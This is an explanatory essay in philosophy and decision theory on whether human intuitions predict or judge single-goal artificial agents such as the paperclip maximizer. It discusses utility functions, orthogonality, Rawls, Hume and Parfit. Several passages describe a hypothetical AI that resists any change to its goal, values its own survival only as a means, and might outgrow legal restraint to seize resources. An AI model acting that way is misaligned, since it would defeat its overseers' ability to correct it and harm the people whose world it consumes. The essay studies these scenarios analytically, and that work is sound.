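# Do human moral and strategic intuitions apply to artificial agents with a single terminal goal?

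## What is a single-goal agent, and how does it differ from a person?

A single-goal agent is an imagined decision-maker whose every choice serves one fixed, narrow aim. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an artificial intelligence that values only the number of paperclips. Philosophers, decision theorists and AI safety researchers use such agents to test intuitions, which are judgements people make without consciously reasoning from a rule. People rely on intuitions to judge and predict one another. They expect a rich person to care less about the next thousand pounds, an enemy to soften with time, and a friend to keep a promise. These expectations formed among beings with many aims, limited appetites and feelings about other people, and it is an open question how many of them hold for an agent that has none of these.

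### Goals and utility functions

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives filing a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal. People have no drive to file tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want. The same thing can be a terminal goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. A paperclip maximizer would want paperclips for their own sake and money only to get more of them, while a stationer wants paperclips to sell.

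A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares options by their expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates how to assign the numbers with three holiday destinations. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1. If this person finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so the numbers can be used to compare one agent's options but can't be compared between agents.

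Not every set of preferences fits such a function. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over gambles do so exactly when they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two options, or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, ranks Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam.
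- Continuity: for any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good.
- Independence: mixing the same third prize into two gambles, at the same probability, does not reverse their order.

Preferences that meet all four conditions are "coherent" in the sense used here. The conditions don't limit what the preferences can be about, so they can apply to preferences about holidays, justice or paperclips.

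The paperclip maximizer first appeared in print in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), which used it to illustrate that artificial intellects need not share human motives. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists any attempt to change that goal. It might result from a mistake by well-meaning programmers, and it would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. *Paperclip maximizer*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines the agent's utility exactly, as linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The billionth paperclip therefore adds as much utility as the first. The agent can calculate imperfectly,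 as long as it prefers, of any two actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to produce more paperclips.

Two claims about such agents recur in the literature. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal. It concerns which agents are possible, and Yudkowsky stresses in *Orthogonality Thesis* that it implies nothing about which agents anyone will build or which goals are good. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different terminal goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources.

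### One utility function does not mean one concern

Anyone with coherent preferences has a single utility function to maximise, just as a single-goal machine does, so having one does not distinguish the machine from a person. Suppose a woman cares about her children, her music, her reputation and the fate of strangers, and always knows how much of one she would give up for another. Her utility function is a record of those trade-offs, not a further thing she wants. Having a utility function does not make her selfish either, a misconception that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the selfish preferences common in economic models.

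Several goals can be combined into one utility function. An agent that values one painting as much as three paperclips maximises the number of paperclips plus three times the number of paintings, and this can be described as one goal or two. A utility function can even fit behaviour that serves no purpose. If a function assigns 1 to whatever course of events a stone's behaviour produces and 0 to every other, the stone maximises utility by lying still. So we can predict very little about what an agent will do from the fact that it maximises a utility function, unless we also know which outcomes have high value under that function.

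Brains may also compare different things on a common scale. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) reviews experiments that found neurons in the primate brain whose firing rates encode the expected value of each available action. The animal then takes the action with the highest value, or the first to pass a threshold. A monkey choosing between juice and rest in this way compares them on a single scale, but it still cares about both.

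People's choices are often incoherent. The economist Maurice Allais found the best-known case in the 1950s. In a version with 100 numbered tickets, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many take the certain money. They then choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the remaining tickets. Many now choose the chance at $2,500. Yet the two problems differ only in 66 of the tickets, which pay $2,400 under either option in the first problem and nothing under either option in the second. No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices.

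Completeness is also doubtful, since a reasonable person might be unable to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incomparable goods and risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and questions whether preferences adequately represent human values at all.

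If these critics are right, a paperclip maximizer has a utility function and an ordinary person has none. That difference is real but minor for present purposes. If the woman with the children and the music removed every inconsistency from her preferences, she would have one utility function, but she would still love her children, tire of cake and dislike lying. It is more useful to compare the paperclip maximizer with this idealised person.

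### Five differences from an idealised person

The paperclip maximizer differs from an idealised person in five ways. Its goal is narrow, can never be fully satisfied, and does not change over time. It will use any means to achieve that goal, and it gives no weight to what others want. An agent can have any one of these properties without the others. This matters for testing intuitions, because an expectation that fails for an insatiable agent may still hold for one whose goal is narrow but can be satisfied.

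A goal has narrow content when only one simple feature of the world counts toward it. Bostrom observes that even an intelligent alien would probably have motives related to food, injury or offspring, since evolution would have shaped it. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake.

An agent with a narrow goal can still study a wide range of subjects. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that a machine built to reject every consideration except those that maximise utility would be less creative, and so less intelligent, even at its own task. This is a fair objection to a machine whose designers forbid it whole lines of thought, but a paperclip maximizer need not have such a ban. It would study electromagnetism if it saw that physics would help it make paperclips. Yudkowsky points out that it could do so without curiosity, provided it understands as well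 as a human scientist does why the inquiry is useful. A person can have a narrow goal without the other features of a single-goal agent, like a collector who wants one particular stamp, will not steal it, and will lose interest once it is in the album.

Satiation is the falling value of each further unit of a good to someone who already has much of it. A thousand pounds matters far more to a poor person than to a millionaire. For the paperclip maximizer, each new paperclip adds as much utility as the last, and Muehlhauser and Helm note that its skill at reaching goals does not imply that it will at some point feel it has made enough. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's happiness is insatiable in the same way, since the last happy life counts as much as the first, but this utilitarian gives other beings a great deal of weight. Even a goal with a ceiling does not guarantee a limited appetite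 for resources. Bostrom describes an agent whose whole goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recount them, as long as recounting had no downside for it and left it slightly more certain.

Most people refuse to do certain things even for ends they value, whereas a lie or a theft matters to the paperclip maximizer only through its effect on the number of paperclips. A utility function can also represent scruples, because the description of an outcome can include the fact that the agent lied to bring it about, and the agent can value that outcome less for it. Absolute prohibitions are harder to fit in, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If no benefit of any size can outweigh killing an innocent person, then continuity fails, and even the smallest difference in the chance of a death decides every choice. The agent could not drive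 to work if walking were even slightly safer for others. A heavy but finite penalty avoids the problem. A paperclip maximizer could therefore be built to lie only when a vast number of paperclips is at stake, and a politician could have many aims and no scruples.

The paperclip maximizer also never changes its goal, whereas people often let theirs change. Bostrom notes that someone who decides to have a child may foresee coming to value that child for its own sake, without caring much for children at the time of the decision. A fixed goal need not be strange or hostile. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom expects that a superintelligence whose top goal is friendliness would keep that goal too, and he counts this as a reason to build one. People who focus on one goal often replace it later, as when a man lives for chess at twenty and for sailing at forty. The paperclip maximizer's goal is fixed by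 definition, but whether a real agent would keep its goal is a separate question.

Finally, the agent gives no terminal weight to the wishes of other agents. Their wishes matter to it only as the price of steel does, when they help or hinder production. The agent is indifferent, not malicious. Yudkowsky's entry quotes the line "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". An agent with just one goal can still give terminal weight to another's wishes. Bostrom considers a superintelligence whose sole goal is to serve a particular human, and that human's wishes are all that counts for it. Conversely, an egoist with refined and changeable tastes has many goals but gives nobody else's wishes any terminal weight.

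### Two agents with the same resources

A small calculation shows how much the shape of a utility function matters. Agent A's utility is the number of paperclips it has. Agent B's utility is the square root of its paperclips plus the square root of its paintings. Each agent has 100 units of resource, and one unit makes either one paperclip or one painting.

A makes 100 paperclips. B makes 50 paperclips and 50 paintings, because the square root makes each extra item of either kind add less utility than the one before, so B gains by making whichever it has fewer of. B's utility is √50 + √50, or about 14.1, compared with 10 if it had made only paperclips.

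Now suppose that each agent, before spending anything, can trade its 100 units for a 50% chance of 300 units and a 50% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth 150 units to A on average, more than the 100 it has, so A accepts. If B won, it would make 150 of each good, for a utility of about 24.5. Half of that is about 12.2, which is less than the 14.1 B gets without gambling, so B declines. At these odds, A accepts any prize above 200 units, but B needs more than 400.

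Agent B differs from Agent A in having both a second good and satiation. Two further agents each have only one of these features. Agent C values only the square root of the number of paperclips it has. Agent D values paperclips and paintings equally and linearly.

| Agent | Utility | Use of 100 units | Utility of keeping them | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | paperclips | all paperclips | 100 | 150 | accepts |
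| B | √paperclips + √paintings | 50 of each | 14.1 | 12.2 | declines |
| C | √paperclips | all paperclips | 10 | 8.7 | declines |
| D | paperclips + paintings | any split | 100 | 150 | accepts |

C has only one goal, like A, but is as cautious as B. D has two goals but gambles exactly as A does. So the caution comes from satiation, not from having a second goal.

The balance between goods depends on satiation too. Suppose each painting now takes two units to make. B makes about 67 paperclips and 17 paintings. D stops making paintings, so an observer could no longer tell it from A. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) treats the paperclip maximizer as one case of a wider failure to balance several objectives, and reports that the traditional way to include more objectives is to add terms to the function and set their relative weights. If each term is linear and the number of units needed to make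 each good is constant, as it is for D, an agent given a second goal will usually still put all its resources into one good, and the weights will determine only which one.

A and a person differ more when offers are repeated. Suppose A can stake everything it has ten times in a row, at even odds of tripling it or losing it all. It accepts every time. Its chance of ending with anything is 1 in 1,024, but in that case it holds about 5.9 million units, so its average outcome is nearly 5,800 units. Most people would stop after a win or two. A keeps accepting because it values each extra unit equally, however many it already has.

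### Evidence that human values are many

People seem to resemble B more than A, though even B is a crude model. Muehlhauser and Helm summarise research in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, which finds at least two valuation processes working together. One repeats whatever brought reward before, and the other uses a representation of a desired state of affairs. The brain may also compute an item's value by combining values for several of its properties. It usually measures value against a reference point that shifts, for instance with what the person is attending to or believes they own.

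Biology suggests that organisms differ more sharply from maximisers. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes even a very simple organism as having several drives at once, each with its own set point, such as for temperature, acidity, or the balance of water and salts. Each drive is a constraint to satisfy, so an animal that has reached the right temperature gains nothing from more heat, whereas B always gains a little from another painting. Goals of this kind can also violate the independence condition. For example, an animal might have to keep its average risk of meeting a predator below some limit. If foraging all day exceeds the limit but foraging half the time does not, then mixing in a safe option makes an unacceptable plan acceptable, a pattern that maximising a single quantity cannot reproduce.

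Muehlhauser and Helm also imagine a machine that maximises pleasure. It might fill the universe with tiny minds, each repeating one blissful moment. Most people recoil from this, which suggests that pleasure is not all they value. Intuition is better evidence here than it would be about the machine's behaviour, because the question is what those same people value.

None of this quite proves that people have many terminal goals. Several valuation processes could all serve one end, and a hedonist would say that food, music and friendship matter only for the pleasure they give. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that each person may have something like a hidden utility function in the goal-directed system, which habit often overrides. But that function could still include food, music and friendship, and value each less as the person gets more of it. Someone who consistently followed such a function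 would be more like the idealised woman with the children and the music than like a paperclip maximizer.

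## When can an intuition be trusted about an unfamiliar kind of agent?

Nobody has met a paperclip maximizer, so any intuition about one comes from experience of something else, usually people. An intuition transfers to a new kind of agent when whatever made it reliable about people also holds for that agent. For example, a doctor's sense that a grey-faced patient is in danger transfers from one hospital to another because hearts fail in the same way in both, but it does not transfer to a waxwork, which has no heart.

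### What makes an intuition reliable

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposing views of expert judgement. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. In their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. Both accept that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that supplies the answer.

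Intuitive recognition is reliable under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions, but stock picking fails the first because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict its future value. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that people can develop real expertise in decisions, but only under conditions that researchers can specify.

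One of Kahneman and Klein's examples shows how a good intuition can fail on a new kind of case. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Researchers worked out which signs the nurses were using and found that a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who had treated only adults would have misread them.

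Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but his feeling of certainty remained. Kahneman and Klein also conclude that skill at one task often does not extend to another. An auditor who is good at judging unpaid invoices may be bad at spotting fraud.

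Most adults have practiced reading people for decades, often with feedback within seconds. Nobody has practiced with a paperclip maximizer, though it might be even more regular than a person because one fixed goal governs everything it does. People can learn to anticipate a non-human opponent. For example, someone who plays the same chess program every night gets a feel for its moves, although it never tires or gets nervous.

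People who lack practice still come up with answers. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a student who could read fluently at four. Asked to guess her average grade at university, most people choose a figure as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. They have answered an easier question than the one asked. People probably do something similar with artificial agents. Working out what a paperclip maximizer would do is hard, so they imagine what they would do in its place, and the answer can feel like a prediction about the machine.

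### Moral judgements about strange cases

Kahneman and Klein wrote about predictions, which later events confirm or refute. Moral judgements can't be checked this way, but the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene makes a similar argument about them in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). He compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick emotional responses, shaped by evolution, culture and personal experience, and they tend to work on problems like the ones that shaped them. Greene says it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they also worked on problems with which nobody has had adequate experience. For those problems, he recommends relying more on the manual mode, which is slow, explicit reasoning.

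This is a good reason to distrust a gut reaction to a paperclip maximizer, but a weaker reason to trust the reasoning that replaces it, because moral reasoning needs premises, and a premise such as "suffering is bad" seems to rest on intuition too. It is also unclear which problems count as unfamiliar. Lying to a paperclip maximizer is a familiar problem if we describe it as lying, but a new one if we describe it as dealing with an alien mind.

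In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), the philosopher Edouard Machery reviews experiments in which people's verdicts on philosophers' hypothetical cases varied with their culture or with the order in which they read the cases. He attributes this partly to the cases themselves, which describe unusual situations and separate features that normally occur together. He concludes that philosophers should generally suspend judgement about such cases. The paperclip maximizer is a clear example, because readers must imagine high intelligence without boredom or concern for others, and every highly intelligent being they have known could get bored and cared about other people to some extent.

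That conclusion may be too sweeping, because some judgements about unusual cases are stable. Machery and several colleagues asked people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States about someone whose belief is justified but true only by luck. In all four countries, most people denied that this person has knowledge. Their agreement doesn't prove them right, but it shows that people can judge an unusual case consistently.

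Some intuitions also apply to new cases because they track a general principle. We expect a traveller who wants to get to Rome to keep their only ticket, because a competent agent does not destroy the means to its goal for no gain. By the same principle, a paperclip maximizer will not scrap a working paperclip factory for no gain. Moral principles can be equally general. If it is wrong to hurt a dog because the dog suffers, it would be wrong to hurt a machine that suffers, although this principle does not help us find out whether a machine suffers.

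It is hard to know which intuitions can be trusted about an unfamiliar kind of agent. According to Kahneman and Klein, people can't tell where an intuition came from by how it feels. The best remedy is to write down the principle behind the intuition and look for assumptions about people. "An agent will not destroy what it needs" contains none. "An agent that has plenty will stop" assumes that the agent can have enough, so it may fail for one whose appetite has no limit.

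### Substitution, analogy and formal models

Philosophers and decision theorists test intuitions about single-goal agents in three main ways. We can compare them using the intuition that someone who already has a lot will not go to any trouble for a little more, just as a millionaire would not cross a road to pick up a penny.

Substitution replaces the person in a scenario with a single-goal agent and keeps everything else the same. Suppose a paperclip maximizer owns a billion paperclips and sees one more across the road. Most people are much less sure that it will stay where it is than they would be about a person in its place. Yudkowsky uses the same method in his version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, by making the other player a paperclip maximizer.

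However, it is hard to hold everything else fixed. The millionaire leaves the pennies partly because picking them up is undignified, and a reader may assume without noticing that the machine cares about dignity too. Words can also carry over assumptions about humans. When John Rawls wrote that a person who subordinates everything to one end strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad, he was describing a human being. Someone who calls the machine mad may be using Rawls's word without his reasons for it. The test also relies on the unpractised intuition it was meant to check, since we use that intuition to judge the new case.

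People who reason by analogy expect a case to turn out like a similar one they already know. The paperclip maximizer might cross the road, since large companies chase small savings however rich they are, or it might not, since a stamp collector stops buying stamps once the album is full. People can usually find an analogy for the answer they already favour. A good analogy has to share the feature that produces the behaviour, which here is a goal with no limit, and the stamp collector doesn't have one.

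A formal model derives behaviour from stated assumptions. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it owns, it owns *n* of them, and it has nothing else to do for the next minute. Crossing the road would give it *n* + 1 instead of *n*, so it crosses, however large *n* is. Now suppose it also runs a factory that makes 1,000 paperclips a minute, but only while the agent supervises it. Crossing would gain one paperclip and lose 1,000, so the agent stays. To an onlooker, it would look like the millionaire, a rich agent ignoring a trifle. But if the factory closed for repairs, the agent would cross the road, while the millionaire still would not.

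So the ordinary prediction can be right about the machine for a reason unrelated to satiation, and the model shows when that prediction will fail. The method's weakness is that its answer depends on the assumptions. Leaving out the factory reverses the answer, and no calculation can show that a real agent has the utility function in the model.

### Natural selection and the flour beetles

Natural selection resembles a single-goal agent in that it favours only whatever leaves more copies of a gene in later generations, though it has no mind and does not plan. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, uses it to illustrate anthropomorphism, the error of expecting something to work like a human mind when its causes are very different.

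His example is a mistake that several biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, made before the mid-1960s. They believed that animals limit their own breeding so that the group does not run out of food. They reasoned that groups that strip their surroundings die out while groups of restrained breeders survive, so restraint should spread (Sinervo 1997, *Levels of Selection*). George Williams and others objected that an animal that breeds freely leaves more offspring than its restrained neighbours. Because individuals reproduce much faster than groups die out, the free breeders should take over a group long before it collapses.

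Restraint can still win if its benefits go mainly to other restrained animals. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* gives the condition as

C / B < F_ST

where C is the cost of restraint to the animal that shows it, B is the benefit to its neighbours, and F_ST measures how closely related neighbours are on average. If F_ST is 0.1, the benefit must be more than ten times the cost. The essay also describes a simulation with groups of 25, in which altruism cost an animal 3% of its fitness and purely altruistic groups were twice as fit as purely selfish ones. Both types persisted. When the groups had 50 members, or the cost was 6%, the selfish type took over completely.

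Such conditions are rare in nature, but an experimenter can create them. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade founded colonies of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* with 16 adults each and counted the adults 37 days later. In one treatment he started the next round of colonies with beetles from the largest colonies, and in another with beetles from the smallest. In a control treatment, each colony founded its own successor. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the colonies selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. The control colonies shrank from over 200 adults to about 50. Selection between groups therefore had a large effect. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes a later review by Wade's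 student Charles Goodnight, who found that selection between groups had worked in every laboratory experiment.

Yudkowsky says the small colonies stayed small because the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". Wade's 1976 paper, *Group Selection Among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium*, does not support this as a general description. On average, adults in the small colonies ate eggs and larvae at a lower rate than adults in the control colonies, and at about the same rate as adults in the large ones. But the small colonies differed greatly from one another. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while in others the beetles took longer to develop or were less fertile. Wade concluded that there are many ways to achieve a small population. His figures do not single out female larvae. Goldsby and colleagues also write that selection for small groups raised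 cannibalism, which does not match the 1976 averages either.

Yudkowsky's explanation of the biologists' mistake is still plausible. A tribe that expected a famine might agree to have fewer children, and nobody would propose eating the neighbours' children instead. People think of acceptable solutions first and may never reach the others, whereas natural selection has no such order. Cannibalism, which the earlier biologists had not considered, evolved in some of Wade's colonies. But lower fertility, which is close to what they had expected, evolved in others, so someone who confidently predicted cannibalism everywhere would also have been wrong.

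A single terminal goal does not by itself determine how an agent will pursue it. A paperclip maximizer will not necessarily choose the method people find most decent, or the one they find most horrible. Its choice depends on the resources each method requires and the number of paperclips it yields.

The analogy is much weaker on foresight. Natural selection can act only on existing variations, and it favours whatever spreads now, even if the population starves later. A paperclip maximizer could compare plans before trying any of them. If it made its steel with charcoal, it would leave enough trees for the forest to regrow whenever a steady supply of wood meant more paperclips in the long run. Biologists wrongly expected animals to show this kind of restraint.

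### Profit-seeking companies

The AI researcher Katja Grace uses a more familiar comparison, companies, to argue for less alarm. In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), she observes that the usual argument for fearing a powerful single-goal machine seems to apply to companies as well. A company pursues profit, which is not the same as human welfare, and can do things no individual can. If a narrow goal and superhuman abilities were enough to make disaster likely, companies should have caused one. They do real harm, but few people think they will end humanity, so Grace infers that the argument proves too much.

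Companies are made of people who want things other than profit. A manager wants the company to make money, but also wants to keep a clear conscience and stay out of prison. An engineer can refuse to sign off an unsafe bridge. Shareholders mostly want profit in order to buy other things, so profit may not be a terminal goal for anyone involved. The narrow goal is therefore mainly the company's official one, and people with scruples make or review many of its decisions.

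Law also restrains companies, even those without scruples. Suppose a factory could save £1 million by dumping waste in a river, and the fine is £10 million. If the chance of being caught is 20%, dumping costs £2 million on average, so even a pure profit-maximiser would refrain. At a 5% chance, the average cost is only £500,000, and it would dump the waste. The same calculation applies to a paperclip maximiser, since money spent on fines cannot buy steel, so law can restrain it too if the authorities can catch it and make it pay.

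That condition might not hold for a very powerful machine. In an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the economist Robin Hanson's view that legal and social incentives will restrain AIs as they restrain people. Carlsmith objects that Hanson assumes too much, because these incentives may not restrain AIs adequately once they have most of the hard power. The history of companies, which Carlsmith does not discuss, supports him. The East India Company had its own army and ruled Bengal, and it kept collecting land tax there through the famine of 1770, in which millions are thought to have died. Parliament eventually brought the company under control, which it could do because the British state was still stronger.

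Grace anticipates some of these replies, answering that if companies are safe because they consist of people, or because they are not capable enough, then anyone making the argument about AI should say so and show that the machine is different. This is a fair demand. But companies pursue narrow goals through human employees and under courts stronger than they are, so their record provides little evidence about an agent with neither restraint. If a company replaced all its staff with paperclip maximizers, the courts could still punish it, but it would have no human employees who might refuse to carry out its plans.

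## Is it irrational, or mad, to care about only one thing?

Many people feel that no truly intelligent being would turn the universe into paperclips, because it would see that this wasn't worthwhile. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, found signs of this intuition in nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one study, British participants read about an AI or a person whose intelligence suddenly rose. Although they were told that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had, they expected the more intelligent agent to care more about helping others and avoiding harm. They also expected a bigger improvement in the AI than in the person.

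The intuition combines a judgement that caring only about paperclips is irrational with a prediction that a clever agent would not do it. The prediction could be wrong even if the judgement is right, since clever people sometimes do irrational things.

Human history gives the prediction only mixed support. Leonard Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024) cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* lists scientists of very different moral character, including the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and the Nazi physicist Philipp Lenard. Even a strong correlation between intelligence and morality among scientists might not extend to machines, because these scientists were all born with some capacity for affection and shame, which a machine may lack.

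### Rawls on serving a single end

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls calls an aim a dominant end if it takes absolute precedence over everything else a person wants. He understands its appeal. Someone who wants to see both the most famous church in Christendom and the most famous museum, but can visit only Rome or Paris, may have no common measure for comparing the two. An agent with a dominant end, such as a paperclip maximizer, chooses only among means, so only missing information or a hard calculation can leave it unsure what to do.

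Rawls accepts that serving a dominant end does not strictly break the principles of rational choice, or at least not those he calls the counting principles. Under these, a person should use the most effective means, prefer a plan that achieves everything another plan does and more, and prefer the plan more likely to succeed. A paperclip maximizer would follow all of them. Yet Rawls writes that subordinating all our aims to one end "still strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad". He reasons that human good is heterogeneous because human aims are. A man who gives up friendship, music and health for money sacrifices things he also wants for their own sake, and Rawls calls such a self "disfigured".

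That reason does not apply to an agent that never had other aims. A paperclip maximizer that takes a piano apart for its wire gives up nothing it values. Rawls also calls it inhuman to pursue wealth or power without ever moderating that pursuit for the sake of anything else. Calling a person inhuman is a serious criticism, but every machine is inhuman in the literal sense.

Rawls takes his example of a dominant end from Ignatius of Loyola, the sixteenth-century founder of the Jesuits, who held that people should serve God and so save their souls. Loyola thought we should prefer health to sickness, or a long life to a short one, only so far as it serves that end. A paperclip maximizer would likewise value its own survival only so far as it led to more paperclips. But Loyola wrote a course of spiritual exercises to bring people to this state, because people start with other attachments that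 they must overcome, which the machine would not have.

Loyola's end is also much less definite than a number of paperclips. Rawls points out that if God is a moral being, believers still have to work out what God wants wherever revelation and reason leave it unclear, and must weigh one consideration against another, as people usually do. Someone with an end this open can spend a life caring for the sick, keeping promises and teaching children. According to Rawls, the fanaticism becomes obvious when the end is specific, such as political power or material wealth.

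These ends are also unattractive, so readers may be reacting to greed rather than to single-mindedness. Susan Wolf's *Moral Saints* (1982) avoids this problem by considering people devoted to a good end. Wolf defines a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and argues that it would not be particularly rational or desirable for a human being to strive to become one. The saint's moral virtues crowd out other interests and traits that make for a rich character, as when someone who spends every free hour feeding the hungry has no time to learn the oboe.

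Other philosophers think Wolf exaggerates. Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that real saints are not bland. St Francis seems eccentric rather than lacking in individuality, and saints tend to have an exceptional capacity for joy. Carbonell (2009), in *What Moral Saints Look Like*, argues that moral commitment distorts a personality far less than Wolf claims. Both defend saints by arguing that saints keep their individuality, so Adams and Carbonell seem to agree with Wolf that losing it would make a life worse. This debate is about what makes a human life go well, and it gives us no reason to think a paperclip maximizer is making a mistake.

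Calling an agent "mad" also suggests that something has gone wrong with it. If a man cares about nothing but paperclips, we suspect an illness, because healthy people care about food, company and their own safety. But a paperclip maximizer that cares about nothing else is working normally.

### Can an aim be irrational in itself?

Rawls's explanation depends on human psychology, but some philosophers think an aim can be irrational whoever has it. The classic argument against them comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume:

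1. By reasoning, we find out what is true, including which means will achieve which ends.
2. Wanting something for its own sake is not a belief, so it cannot be true or false.
3. Therefore, no reasoning can show that such a want is mistaken.

Hume accepted that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, though he allowed that we can criticise a desire that rests on a false belief. We can correct an agent that wants paperclips because it thinks they cure malaria, but if it wants them for their own sake, there is no false belief to correct.

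Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, offers a counterexample to Hume's conclusion. He imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains normally, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He knows the agony will hurt just as much, and that he will mind it when Tuesday comes. He has no false belief about the pain and is not choosing bad means to his ends, yet his preference seems irrational. If it is, Hume's conclusion is wrong, and caring only about paperclips might be irrational too.

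Sharon Street challenged this example in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), as part of a wider defence of "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose values are bizarre but consistent. Street asks us to imagine the man in detail, including a version of him whose preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is content to have an agonising operation the next day, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to cancel it. He is like two people fighting over one body, which makes it hard to say what is wrong with either set of preferences.

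In Street's other version, the man is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. He feels the pain but stays calm, like a Buddhist monk who can detach himself from the pain of hot coals. Because he does not really suffer, scheduling his operations for Tuesdays no longer seems crazy. The intuition that he is irrational weakens once he is fully coherent.

The philosopher Richard Chappell replied in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Street has changed the example. Street's calm man, locked in a dungeon without a calendar, could tell that it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. His preference therefore follows a real difference in how pain feels. Parfit's example needs someone who feels pain the same way every day and discounts it only because it falls on a Tuesday.

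Chappell suggests a test in which the man must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday that he will be deceived into thinking is Wednesday. The deception prevents him from detaching himself from the pain. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he seems just as irrational as before.

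This reply restores Parfit's example, but a follower of Hume can still reject the intuition behind it. Doing so has a troubling implication. If reasons depend entirely on an agent's own values, a perfectly coherent Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty, would seem to have reason to torture people for fun. On Street's view, it is hard to say that he is making a mistake, although his victims would still have every reason to stop him.

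Even if Parfit is right, the paperclip maximizer does not share the man's fault. He treats identical pains differently depending on the day of the week, but the maximizer gives paperclips that last equally long the same value, whenever and wherever they exist. Someone could object that it draws an arbitrary line elsewhere, by valuing a bent piece of wire and ignoring a nearly identical piece with one bend fewer. But a parent also values their own child far above another who is just as clever and kind, and few people call that irrational. To condemn the paperclip maximizer, we must also claim that paperclips are not worth wanting for their own sake, whatever an agent wants.

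### Arguments that intelligence can serve any goal

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He uses Parfit's man, who could plan his week brilliantly, to separate intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers have in mind. A search for the best plan can work equally well whatever goal defines "best", and this is the basic case for the orthogonality thesis.

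Hume's view would support the thesis, because it implies that a belief about what is good cannot motivate an agent without a desire. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves. A very intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or might have stronger desires that override them. It might also be so unlike a human mind that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

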